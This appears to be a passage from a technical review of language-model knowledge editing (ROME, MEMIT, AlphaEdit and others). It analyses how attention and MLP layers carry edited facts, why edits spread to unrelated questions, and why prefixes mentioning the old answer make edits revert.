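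Fine-tuning the first layer produced the same answer more directly. That layer's MLP output already gave "Intel" a score above 10, and the word ranked first in the residual stream from then on, apparently without a later head having to extract it. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored fact unchanged and only add a signal to the circuit that recalls it, but a handful of cases can't establish that for edits in general.

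### Contributions across layers

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, traced the average route across 1,000 CounterFact facts. They used the logit lens to measure how much each attention layer and each MLP adds to an answer's score. They mainly compared these contributions for the old answer in the original model with those for the new answer in the edited model.

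| Model and method | MLPs at the edited layers | Attention contributions | Mean probability: old answer before, new answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 4.55, compared with 0.13 | jump soon after the edited layer | 0.045, 0.866 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | modest rise over layers 13–17 | jump further up, around layers 25–35 | 0.046, 0.614 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, ROME | modest rise | jump at layers 19–21 | 0.000025, 0.000196 |
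| LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT | almost no change over layers 4–8 | jump at layers 17–22 | 0.000025, 0.000117 |

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edits adds 35 times as much to the new answer as it added to the old one before the edit, and attention starts adding to the new answer almost immediately afterward. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer looks nearly normal, and the new answer gains its lead many layers later. MEMIT makes smaller changes in several layers, which together produce a similar rise in attention's contribution. Holmov and colleagues call these large attention contributions overattention and argue that edits succeed through them, whereas other researchers had treated unusual attention in edited models as a side effect.

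The contrast in GPT-2 XL arises partly because the comparison is between weakly recalled facts and a strong edit. The old answers had an average probability of 0.045, which suggests that the sample includes many facts the model could barely recall. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.39 for facts that GPT-2 XL can recall. Edited facts still had higher probabilities, at 0.98 with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles many facts at once, and 0.65 with MEMIT.

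Gupta and colleagues trace these high values to the optimisation of the target vector, which keeps raising the new answer's probability after that answer has become the top prediction. When they stopped optimising as soon as the new answer came first on all the optimisation prompts, the average for EMMET fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Early stopping also raised the share of AlphaEdit edits that worked from 73% to 88% after 10,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B. Gupta and colleagues did not measure attention contributions, but an edit that ends at 0.47 probably needs a smaller contribution from attention than one that ends at 0.98. If so, some of the overattention in GPT-2 XL comes from how long the editor optimises, and an edit can work with less overattention.

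The probabilities for LLaMA-3.2 are harder to accept. The edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on practically every prompt, yet the new answer's probability averages only 0.0002. For Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.49 on known facts and between 0.75 and 0.99 on edited ones, and the difference in model size is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One possible cause is that Holmov and colleagues score a different token from the one the model produces, for example because a space is missing before the word. The LLaMA curves would then follow the wrong token too, so the GPT-2 XL results are safer to rely on.

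Even there, the value of 4.55 needs an explanation, because an MLP edited at the subject should contribute almost nothing directly at the final position. Holmov and colleagues do not say which token they measured. If they measured at the subject, the curves show how the new answer builds up there, not how it reaches the final position. If they measured at the final position, the edited matrix must also be acting on keys it was not written for. The second reading is possible for GPT-2 XL, because the average ROME edit raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, from 17.8 to 44.5. A MEMIT edit of 1,000 facts left perplexity at 17.9.

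### Successful and failed edits

Cao and colleagues avoid two of these problems by measuring at the final position and using only facts that the unedited model answered correctly. For each editing method, they compare about 50 successful edits with about 50 failed ones, counting an edit as successful if accuracy on the new answer rises to at least 0.9. The methods are ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single MLP, and in-context editing, which changes no weights and instead places 16 worked examples and a statement of the new fact before the question.

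When an edit succeeds, the middle and later attention layers supply most of the gain for the new answer in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. The MLPs add very little to it in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs both weaken the old answer. Some difference between successful and failed edits is expected, since a failed edit by definition leaves the new answer too weak, but the definition doesn't imply that most of the gain would come from attention.

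The pattern is similar for all four methods, including in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't be evidence that someone has edited the weights. An in-context prompt contains the new answer as text, and that text can influence the final position only through attention. The comparison is also less clean for this method because the edited run has a much longer prompt than a plain question. Unedited models behave in much the same way. Geva and colleagues found an attention layer writing the eventual answer to the final position in about two thirds of GPT-2 XL's correct answers. After an edit, attention may simply promote New York the way it used to promote Paris.

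### Steering attention in an unedited model

All of this evidence is observational. To test it, Cao and colleagues built MEGA, a method that changes a model's answers by altering its internal vectors during a run, with the weights left as they were. They collect vectors at the last token from prompts that lead to the old answer and from prompts that lead to the new one. After compressing the vectors to 512 dimensions, they fit a linear map that moves the first group onto the second:

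$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

A detector checks whether a new prompt concerns the edited fact. If it does, MEGA applies the map across a range of layers, to the residual stream just after each attention layer has added its output. Cao and colleagues also tried the map on the attention outputs alone and on the MLP outputs alone. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the new answer appeared on the edit prompt at these rates:

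| Vectors steered | Layers 0–25 | Layers 15–40 | Layers 22–47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 18% | 98% | 89% |
| MLP outputs | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Stream after attention (MEGA) | 22% | 99% | 99% |

In LLaMA2-7B, steering layers 13 to 31 had success rates of 94% for attention outputs, 0% for MLP outputs and 99% for MEGA. The first two rates are better evidence of how the answer enters the residual stream, because MEGA replaces part of the stream and so should succeed in late layers whatever the route. SAKE, an earlier steering method, also reaches 99% by changing only the stream at the last layer of GPT-2 XL. Steering attention outputs works only if the answer can enter the stream through attention at that depth. It failed in the early layers, and steering the attention output of layer 20, 25 or 30 alone succeeded only about 1% of the time. The new answer seems to need many attention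 layers, each contributing a part.

The experiment gives attention an advantage over the MLPs that the table doesn't show. Steering attention from layer 15 onwards also changes the input of every later MLP, which can add to the effect. Steering the MLPs instead leaves the vector at the subject unchanged, so the attention heads still read Paris from it and the MLPs have to outweigh them. The experiment shows that steering attention outputs in the middle and later layers is enough to make an unedited model give a new answer. It does not show that a ROME edit depends on the same layers, although Cao and colleagues had found its largest contributions there.

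MEGA has a mixed record as an editing method. Its average CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL is 0.96, against 0.93 for SAKE and 0.62 for ROME. Most of its lead over ROME comes from two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new answer, where MEGA scores 1.00 on both and ROME scores 0.36 and 0.07. On the remaining measures (success on the edit prompt, on paraphrases and on unrelated facts), MEGA averages 0.93 and ROME 0.89. Cao and colleagues also tested MEGA on Popular, a set of questions about the consequences of an edit. MEGA only equals SAKE there on GPT-2 XL, at 0.50, and falls behind ROME on LLaMA2-7B, with 0.42 to ROME's 0.50. Controlling one answer well at the final position evidently does not make the model's facts consistent.

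### What the later MLPs do

Both teams report that attention is mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, but they disagree about the MLPs above the edit. Holmov and colleagues report that these MLPs follow broadly similar paths for old and new answers, and infer that they continue to process the original fact. Cao and colleagues report that MLPs help suppress the original fact. Both teams studied GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

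The two papers' findings could differ because they use different measures. Holmov and colleagues compare the score of Paris before the edit with the score of New York after it. Cao and colleagues use log-probabilities and compare each answer's values before and after the edit. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to the score of whichever answer is already ahead. In the unedited model, it adds 1 to Paris at a layer where Paris has a probability of 5%. In the edited model, it adds 1 to New York at a layer where New York already has a probability of 90%.

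| Contribution of the MLP | Unedited model | Edited model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the leading answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of New York | −0.08 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| Log-probability of Paris | +0.92 | −0.93 | −1.85 |

Holmov and colleagues' comparison would show no difference between the two models. Cao and colleagues' comparison would show an MLP that hardly helps New York and strongly suppresses Paris, which is their result for GPT-2 XL. Because probabilities add up to one, anything that raises New York's score also lowers the log-probability of Paris, even if Paris's own score stays the same. The example shows only that both findings can be true of the same MLP. Settling the matter would require applying both measures to the same edits.

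The example also shows a gap in Holmov and colleagues' inference that later MLPs still process the original fact. The two curves match even though the MLP has stopped supporting Paris altogether. Showing that later MLPs still process the fact requires tracking the old answer through the edited model, which Holmov and colleagues do for MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layers add more to the scores of both the old and new answers than the same layers did before the edit. Part of this increase may be shared by many words, and a shared increase would not change the probabilities.

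Holmov and colleagues also report an exception to these similar paths in LLaMA-3.2. After a ROME edit, MLP contributions jump at layers 20 to 22, just after the jump in attention. Both jumps disappear when a trained mask removes part of the edited weights, so they conclude that the MLPs were reacting to attention.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made a third kind of measurement on an edit close to the running example. They used MEMIT to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B. To see what the MLPs were doing, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates a model's MLPs with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can interpret many of these features from the texts that activate them. Friedman and Song recorded which features were active on the same prompt before and after the edit.

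The features that disappeared were mostly at the final position, in layers 15 to 25. One responds to text such as "Grand Palais at Paris", another to mentions of the Louvre. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and at the final position in late layers. A feature that promotes "Italy" became active at the subject, and one that responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy" became active at the final position. Lower-ranked features for Roman antiquity and the papacy also appeared, while a feature for the French Revolution disappeared. The same pattern appeared when Friedman and Song changed the religion of the Taj Mahal from Islam to Christianity and the developer of the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft.

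On this evidence, the later MLPs do change at the final position and stop producing many of the old answer's features, which supports Cao and colleagues. The curves of Holmov and colleagues could still look alike if the Rome features add about as much to Rome as the Paris features used to add to Paris. Since the transcoder imitates only MLPs, it can't show whether the MLPs changed by themselves or because attention brought them different input. Attention seems the more likely cause, because neither ROME nor MEMIT edits the MLPs in those late layers.

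The transcoder is less reliable after the edit because it learned its features from the original model. On edited prompts, a score for how fully the features account for the model's computation fell by about 0.3 at the median, and it was only 0.49 for the Eiffel Tower edit. The score barely changed on prompts about unrelated subjects. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the score, so Friedman and Song kept the original version. Some Paris features may therefore seem to vanish because the transcoder no longer describes the model well. In a test on 24 edits, Friedman and Song suppressed the vanished features in the unedited model, and the old answer's score fell sharply. It fell about as far when they suppressed an equal number of features chosen for their influence on the old answer. The vanished features do support the old answer, but choosing features because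 they vanished is no better at identifying the ones that matter than ranking them by influence.

### Whether edits hijack attention

Holmov and colleagues say that edits succeed "by hijacking attention", because later layers "attend disproportionately" to the amplified signal from the edited MLP. Taken literally, this means that after the edit, heads should put more attention weight on "Tower" and less on other tokens. However, their decomposition measures how much attention layers add to an answer's score, and they report no attention weights. A contribution is the product of a weight and a value, so a larger value at "Tower" would also raise the curves. In the invented head described earlier, the edit raised the contribution twelvefold, but it would still have risen tenfold if the attention weight had not changed.

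A larger value could also explain the suppression of Paris, even if no head changes where it attends. Heads read a normalised copy of the residual stream, in which every vector has roughly the same length. Suppose the vector at "Tower" is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 4 from the rest of the model and one of length 3 from the MLP that ROME will edit. Scaled to a total length of 1, the parts measure 0.80 and 0.60. If the edit lengthens the MLP's part to 12, they measure 0.32 and 0.95 after scaling. A head that gives "Tower" the same attention weight as before then passes on 58% more of what the MLP wrote and 60% less of everything else, including whatever favoured Paris.

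Gupta and colleagues call an effect of this kind importance hacking. In Llama3-8B, the edited matrices grow over thousands of successive edits, to more than ten times their original norm with MEMIT and twice with AlphaEdit. Larger matrices produce longer vectors on average, so the edited layers gain influence over the output and the rest of the model loses it. A single ROME edit need not enlarge the matrix much, but it can still make the matrix produce a long vector for the one key it targets.

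The trained mask does not show whether the edit changed the attention weights or the values. When the mask shrinks the edited MLP's contribution in GPT-2 XL, attention contributions also fall, but they would in either case. The "controller" head is slight evidence for a change in values, since Yao and colleagues describe it as extracting "Intel" from the subject's position, where it had read "controller" before the edit. But they give no attention weights for it after the edit either.

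To test whether a successful edit depends on changed attention weights, one could run edited GPT-2 XL on the plain prompt with only its attention weights replaced by those of the original model. Wang and colleagues did this swap for a different problem, in which an edit spreads to unrelated questions. If New York remained the top answer, the changed values would be enough to carry the edit. If Paris returned, the edit would depend on heads reading more from the subject, and "hijacking" would be a fair description.

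## Attention drawn too strongly to the edited subject

Wang and colleagues measured attention weights in edited models to explain why edits spread to unrelated questions. When a prompt mentions the edited subject, the model tends to give the new answer to any question. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, GPT-J may complete a sentence about the tower's colour with "New York", and it may also say the Pyramids are there. Wang and colleagues call this specificity failure. The usual locality prompts don't detect it because they never mention the edited subject.

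### Two tests that mention the subject

The Relation test keeps the edited subject but changes the question, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model passes if it gives the correct colour a higher probability than New York. The Distract Neighborhood test states the edited fact, then applies the same question to a different subject: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The model passes if it gives Paris a higher probability than New York.

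Wang and colleagues ran both tests on 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a dataset about popular Wikipedia entities. They used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers might reasonably change with the edit. For example, an edit that makes Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen may also change his birthplace, but it should not change his gender.

ROME lowered GPT-J's Relation score from 79.73 to 11.94, while its score on ordinary neighbouring prompts fell only from 82.43 to 80.26. Distract Neighborhood prompts add a sentence to the neighbouring prompts. That sentence alone lowered unedited GPT-J's score from 82.43 to 61.99, and the edit lowered it further to 30.42. On Relation prompts, the edited model gave the new answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct one 3.3%. The correct answers had averaged only 8.8% before the edit, so many of them were already weak.

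Other models and methods have the same problem to varying degrees. In Llama3-8B, ROME cut the Relation score from 92.66 to 29.38, but the Distract Neighborhood score only from 64.25 to 52.21. MEMIT lowered GPT-J's scores to 25.78 and 38.00, respectively. (Two of the paper's tables list lower MEMIT scores for GPT-J, but these match the Llama3 results and are probably a copying error.) WISE, which stores edits in a side memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 25.24 and 5.87. The damage can also extend to tasks unrelated to the subject. When Wang and colleagues put the edited sentence before multiple-choice questions about everyday physical knowledge, ROME lowered the accuracy of GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) from 76.5% to 72.8%, though GPT-J's accuracy hardly changed.

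Other groups describe similar behaviour. *REACT* (2025) gives the example of an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Doncic from the Mavericks to the Lakers. When asked whom he plays with, the edited model may answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the term "Editing Overfit" for cases where the edited model gives the new answer too high a probability. They find that this also hinders reasoning from the edited fact.

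Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models on negated prompts. They edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English", even when the edit had instead been that her language was *not* English. All nine editing methods failed the negation test on all four datasets. Unedited language models also often handle negation badly, which may explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing ties the answer to the subject's last token and leaves the other words of the prompt with little influence. That would fit a change in attention, but they did not measure attention weights.

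### From the edited layer to the final position

In the experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues copied outputs from edited GPT-J into the unedited model. The probability of the correct answer fell most when they copied outputs from the MLPs near the edited layer or from attention at the final position in the middle and upper layers. Copying these outputs also raised the probability of the new answer, so a single flow of information probably causes both changes. Copying outputs from the last few layers instead made the correct answer slightly more likely. Wang and colleagues attribute this to late components that normally suppress confident predictions.

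To see whether the heads had changed where they read, Wang and colleagues compared the attention weights of the final position before and after the edit. They call the change attention drift and measure it as

$$\text{drift} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_{\ell,h}\,\|\,\alpha'_{\ell,h}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha\,\|\,\alpha') = \sum_p \alpha_p \log\frac{\alpha_p}{\alpha'_p}$$

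where α and α′ are the weights of one head in the unedited and edited model. The sum covers layers 16 to 22 for Distract Neighborhood and 14 to 23 for Relation, where attention outputs had mattered most. Prompts with more drift gave the new answer a higher probability, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62.

This measure ignores direction. A head whose weight on "Tower" rises from 0.30 to 0.60 adds 0.18 to the drift, and one whose weight falls from 0.60 to 0.30 adds 0.19. Wang and colleagues therefore tried narrower measures too, which separate the edited subject from the rest of the prompt and single heads from the total:

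| Measure | Correlation, Distract Neighborhood | Correlation, Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift over all heads and tokens | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Largest rise in any one head on the last subject token, added over layers | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Largest change in any one head on other tokens, added over layers | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Total rise over all heads on the last subject token | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Length of the edited subject's vector | 0.01 | 0.31 |

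Among the three narrower measures, the largest rise in any single head's attention to the last subject token is most strongly linked to the error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is a few heads attending too strongly to "Tower". The evidence for this is stronger on Distract Neighborhood than on Relation, where attention drift over all heads and tokens predicts the error better than any single-head measure.

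Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.55 and 0.62, explain only 30% and 38% of the variance in the new answer's probability. Drift and the error could also share a cause. A forceful edit might both attract more attention to "Tower" and make its vector raise the probability of New York more, in which case drift would predict the error without producing all of it. The length of the edited vector is a poor predictor, which rules out length alone as the shared cause. But a vector can raise that probability more without getting longer, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the value contributions of individual heads.

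### Putting the old attention weights back

The swap described earlier tests causation by running the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. Swapping them in the middle and upper layers raised the probability of the correct answer by 28.6% on one test and 739.2% on the other, and cut the probability of the new answer by 54.0% and 89.6%, respectively.

The paper's text doesn't say which test each pair of figures belongs to, but their sizes fit only one assignment. After the edit, the correct answer had an average probability of 10.45% on Distract Neighborhood. A rise of 28.6% takes it to 13.4%, almost the unedited model's 13.81%, while a rise of 739% would take it to 88%. So 28.6% and 54.0% belong to Distract Neighborhood, and 739.2% and 89.6% to Relation. The 739.2% rise on Relation is still odd, because from a starting point of 3.29% it implies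 a probability of 28%, three times that of the unedited model. The patching test may have used a different sample of prompts with a lower starting point. The 89.6% fall in the new answer's probability is easier to interpret.

In a narrower version of the test, Wang and colleagues reset only one score per head, the pre-softmax attention score from the final position to the last subject token. The softmax then redistributes the weight among the other tokens. This worked nearly as well as replacing all the weights. The result is much stronger evidence for the conclusion about "Tower" than the correlations are.

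The changed weights are therefore necessary for much of the failure, though perhaps only in combination with the edited vector, which stayed in place at "Tower" in every run. Wang and colleagues do not report the reverse swap, which would test whether the weights alone can cause the failure. No other group appears to have repeated the patching test. Later studies of negation and overfitting confirm the wrong answers, but the explanation that attention causes them still rests on one paper.

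### Why an edit changes the attention weights

ROME never asks for more attention to the subject. It asks only for a vector *z* that makes New York likely, and raising attention is one way to get there. If a head contributes αv to New York's score, the gradient that guides the search has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial(\alpha v)}{\partial z} = v\,\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial z} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}$$

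The first part favours vectors that attract more attention, and the second favours vectors from which the head writes more of New York. Wang and colleagues deleted the first part for 100 edits in GPT-2 XL. The search was then no longer directed at changing the attention weights, but they could still change because the model recomputes them from each new *z*.

The new answer still reached a probability above 95% for about half of the facts, but it fell short of that for the rest, often by a wide margin.

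| Facts | Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to edit | Unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | ROME without attention gradient | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard to edit | Unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | ROME without attention gradient | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

ROME's edits to the easy facts did not need the gradient through the attention weights, and including it lowered the Distract Neighborhood score by 24 points. Edits to the hard facts often failed without that gradient, so they seem to depend on attracting attention to the subject. Ordinary ROME also caused the most drift on the hard facts, with a correlation of 0.75 between drift and difficulty.

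Holmov and colleagues object that the work on attention drift explains why edits do damage but not why they succeed. That is true of the main experiments, but this one also offers some evidence about why edits succeed. It suggests that the claim of "hijacked" attention holds for some edits but not others. The evidence is limited because it comes from only a hundred edits in one old model. The experiment also does not freeze the attention weights, so even the easy edits may have benefited from some drift.

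### Restraining the heads

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new vector. At each step it compares the current weights on the last subject token with those of the unedited model. In each layer, it selects the heads that give this token more weight than *any* head of that layer gave it before the edit:

$$H_\ell = \Big\{\,h : \alpha^{z}_{\ell,h}[s] > \max_{h'} \alpha_{\ell,h'}[s]\,\Big\}$$

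Here *s* is the last subject token, α the unedited model's weights and αᶻ the weights with the vector *z* in place. The penalty measures how far the selected heads have moved from their old weights, on average over *N* versions of the edit prompt with different random prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SADR}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h\in H_\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_{\ell,h}\,\|\,\alpha^{z}_{\ell,h}\big)$$

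The editor then minimises ROME's usual objective plus γ times this penalty. The rest of the method is the same, except that the search takes more steps (80 in GPT-J, compared with 20 for ROME).

In a made-up example, a layer has four heads whose weights on "Tower" were 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 before the edit and are 0.35, 0.12, 0.45 and 0.38 at some step of the search. The ceiling is 0.40, so SADR selects only the third head. It does not penalize the first head, although that head's weight is now seven times what it was. The penalty pulls the third head back towards 0.30, but stops once its weight drops to 0.40, because the head then leaves the selected set. SADR keeps every head within the layer's original range, but a head's weight can still change a lot within that range.

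| Model and method | Relation: unedited, edited, with SADR | Distract Neighborhood: unedited, edited, with SADR | Paraphrases: edited, with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 79.73, 11.94, 27.75 | 61.99, 30.42, 49.35 | 99.58, 96.36 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 79.73, 25.78, 34.68 | 61.99, 38.00, 47.35 | 95.47, 93.21 |
| Llama3-8B, ROME | 92.66, 29.38, 47.67 | 64.25, 52.21, 58.51 | 99.52, 96.90 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 83.76, 15.11, 34.89 | 58.34, 8.84, 34.95 | 98.75, 96.13 |

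For GPT-J under ROME, SADR recovers 60% of the loss on Distract Neighborhood but only 23% of the loss on Relation. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. Their patching test is evidence against erasure, since restoring the old attention weights made the right answers to Relation prompts more likely again. Another possible reason is that SADR checks the heads only on the edit prompt. A question about the tower's colour may rely on other heads, which the penalty didn't restrain.

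The edit still holds on nearly all paraphrases, but by a smaller margin. In the table, GPT-J's score under ROME barely changes on the edit prompt (99.88 to 99.76) and drops by about three points on paraphrases. These scores measure only how often New York is more probable than Paris. New York's average probability on paraphrases falls much further, from 76.9% to 53.7% in GPT-J and from 64.1% to 47.0% in Llama3-8B.

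SADR does more than make the edit weaker. ROME gives the new answer an average probability of 99% on GPT-J's edit prompts, and *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports similarly high values for AlphaEdit, so there is room to weaken these edits. Wang and colleagues tested other ways of weakening ROME on 500 facts, by using fewer steps, a lower learning rate, or a stronger version of the term that preserves what kind of thing the subject is. SADR gave a better trade-off than any of these between the new answer's probability where it belongs and the correct answer's probability on the two tests.

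Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to all heads, which gave slightly worse results for both the edit and specificity at every penalty strength they tried. The differences were within about two percentage points. They infer that drift itself is harmless and that only attention beyond the unedited model's range needs correcting. This fits the gradient experiment, in which the harder edits needed some change in attention to succeed. Penalising every head limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it also penalises heads that have begun to attend less to the subject. However, the comparison does not show that SADR selects the right heads, because Wang and colleagues did not test the penalty on an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

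## How later attention heads bring the old answer back

An edit that draws too much attention to "Tower" makes New York appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Edited models can also give the old answer, Paris, to the question that the edit changed. Xie and colleagues found that placing a short text about the old answer before the prompt can cause this. They trace the old answer's return to a few attention heads near the end of the network and to a weakening of the new answer at the subject.

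### Superficial edits

Let $f'(x)$ be the edited model's answer to a prompt *x*, and let $a \oplus x$ be the same prompt with a text *a* in front of it. Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if

$$f'(x) = o^* \quad \text{and} \quad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

In other words, the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt and the old answer when the prefix precedes it. They use three kinds of prefix:

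- A summary of the old answer from Wikipedia, up to three sentences long. After an edit that moves the headquarters of the CTV Television Network from Toronto to London, a description of Toronto precedes the prompt.
- The old answer, repeated several times. "Apple" appears ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by", where the edit has installed the BBC.
- A question that names the subject, the relation and the old answer. "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" precedes "Internet Explorer 10 was created by", where the edit has installed IBM.

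None of these examples states the old fact. The description of Toronto doesn't mention CTV, and the question leaves open who created the browser. But every prompt contains the old answer, so a head that merely copies words from the prompt could also produce it.

Two measures record how often the old answer returns:

$$\mathrm{OM} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f'(a \oplus x) = o\big], \qquad \mathrm{OP} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)\big]$$

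OM is the share of prompts on which the model predicts the old answer. OP is the share on which the old answer is more probable than the new one. They differ on prompts where the old answer is more probable than the new one but a third word is more probable than both. The gap is usually a few percentage points on CounterFact facts, but it can be far larger on facts from zsRE. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after MEMIT edits, with the summary as prefix, the old answer was more probable than the new one on 21 of 22 prompts (an OP of 95.45%), but the model predicted it on only 7 (an OM of 31.82%).

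### How often edits revert

When the summary came before the prompt, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct predicted the old answer on 54.95% of the test prompts after ROME edits and on 72.53% after AlphaEdit. Both methods scored 100% on efficacy for the same edits. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports a similar gap, which it calls "surface compliance", between high benchmark scores and what edited models retain. The table gives OM in percent for CounterFact facts.

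| Model | Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| | MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 55.95 | 52.60 | 64.20 |
| | MEMIT | 34.52 | 30.73 | 37.04 |
| | AlphaEdit | 53.57 | 47.92 | 40.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 59.52 | 48.72 | 68.48 |
| | MEMIT | 74.21 | 79.49 | 66.30 |
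| | AlphaEdit | 72.62 | 67.95 | 55.43 |

The most effective prefix and the most robust editing method both vary from case to case. In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's edits revert less often than those of the other two methods under all three prefixes, but in Qwen2.5-14B they revert more often than the others under two of the three.

Xie and colleagues measured these rates only on prompts that had already caused a failure, so they aren't failure rates among all edits. They started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly and edited each one with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which uses a separately trained network to produce the weight changes. They then kept the prompts on which the model returned to the old answer after at least one of the three edits. The OM rates of these three methods must therefore add up to at least 100%, however rare reversion is among edits in general. For LLaMA3-8B with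 the summary, they add up to 143%. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the filter removed, so readers can't calculate the overall rate.

AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, so its 72.53% failure rate is easier to interpret. It usually fails on prompts where at least one of the other methods failed. However, the sample is small, with 91 prompts from 59 edits. AlphaEdit failed on 66 of the prompts and ROME on 50. AlphaEdit's edits also held on fewer paraphrases than ROME's (83.90% compared with 94.92%), so they may have been weaker to begin with.

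*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives a better idea of how common the problem is because it tests 1,000 edits per method. A prefix containing the old answer lowered edit success by 38.2% in Llama3 and 40.4% in Mistral. A prefix containing the subject lowered it by only 6.1% and 13.3%, and one containing the new answer raised it by 3.3% in Llama3 and lowered it by 5.9% in Mistral. Mentioning the old answer therefore does much more damage than just adding text before the prompt. Words related to the old answer also lowered success, by 16.5% and 18.2%. A failed edit doesn't necessarily mean the old answer returned, since the model may have favored a third word.

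The prefix can also be a trained signal instead of ordinary text. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trains a prompt signal to bring old answers back, and it does so for 80% of edited facts that were not used in its training.

### Where the prefix takes effect

To find out where the prefix acts, Xie and colleagues used the patching experiment described earlier, which copies vectors from the run with the prefix into a run on the plain prompt. In the early layers, copying the vector at the last subject token made the new answer less likely, but did not make the old answer more likely than the new one. In the later layers, copying the vector at the final position did make the old answer more likely than the new one. They call this crossover the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

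Some of the reversal is inevitable, since the test prompts are ones that make edited models revert and patching the final position after the last layer reproduces that result. The contrast with patching the subject is more informative. If the prefix acted only by changing the vector at "Tower", copying that vector alone should bring Paris back, but it doesn't. Something else must add Paris at the final position late in the network.

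Xie and colleagues propose that, in the early layers, the prefix hinders the build-up of the new answer at the subject without adding much of the old one. In their account, later attention layers then write the old answer into the residual stream at the final position.

### The new answer weakens at the subject

The evidence for the first effect comes from the logit lens. Xie and colleagues define an inhibition score for the new answer at layer ℓ,

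$$\mathrm{IS}^{\ell}(o^*) = -\log P_{\mathrm{LL}}\big(o^* \mid h_s^{\ell}\big)$$

where $h_s^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last subject token and $P_{\mathrm{LL}}$ is the probability that the lens assigns. If the lens gives New York a probability of 1%, the score is 4.6, and if the probability falls to 0.1%, the score rises to 6.9. A uniform guess over LLaMA3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.8.

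In edited LLaMA3-8B, the score falls gradually across layers as the new answer builds up. With the prefix, the score stays higher than on the plain prompt in the earlier layers, roughly 5 to 15. The new answer still builds up at the subject, but less strongly.

Xie and colleagues do not explain how the prefix causes this, but ROME's method suggests one possibility. A paragraph about Paris may move the key at "Tower" further from ROME's averaged key than the short random prefixes do. If the new key's overlap with the averaged key, as measured in ROME's update formula, is only 70%, the edited matrix adds only 70% of the change from Paris to New York. Alternatively, the matrix may add the full change and later layers may weaken it. Comparing the edited MLP's output at "Tower" with and without the prefix could distinguish between these explanations.

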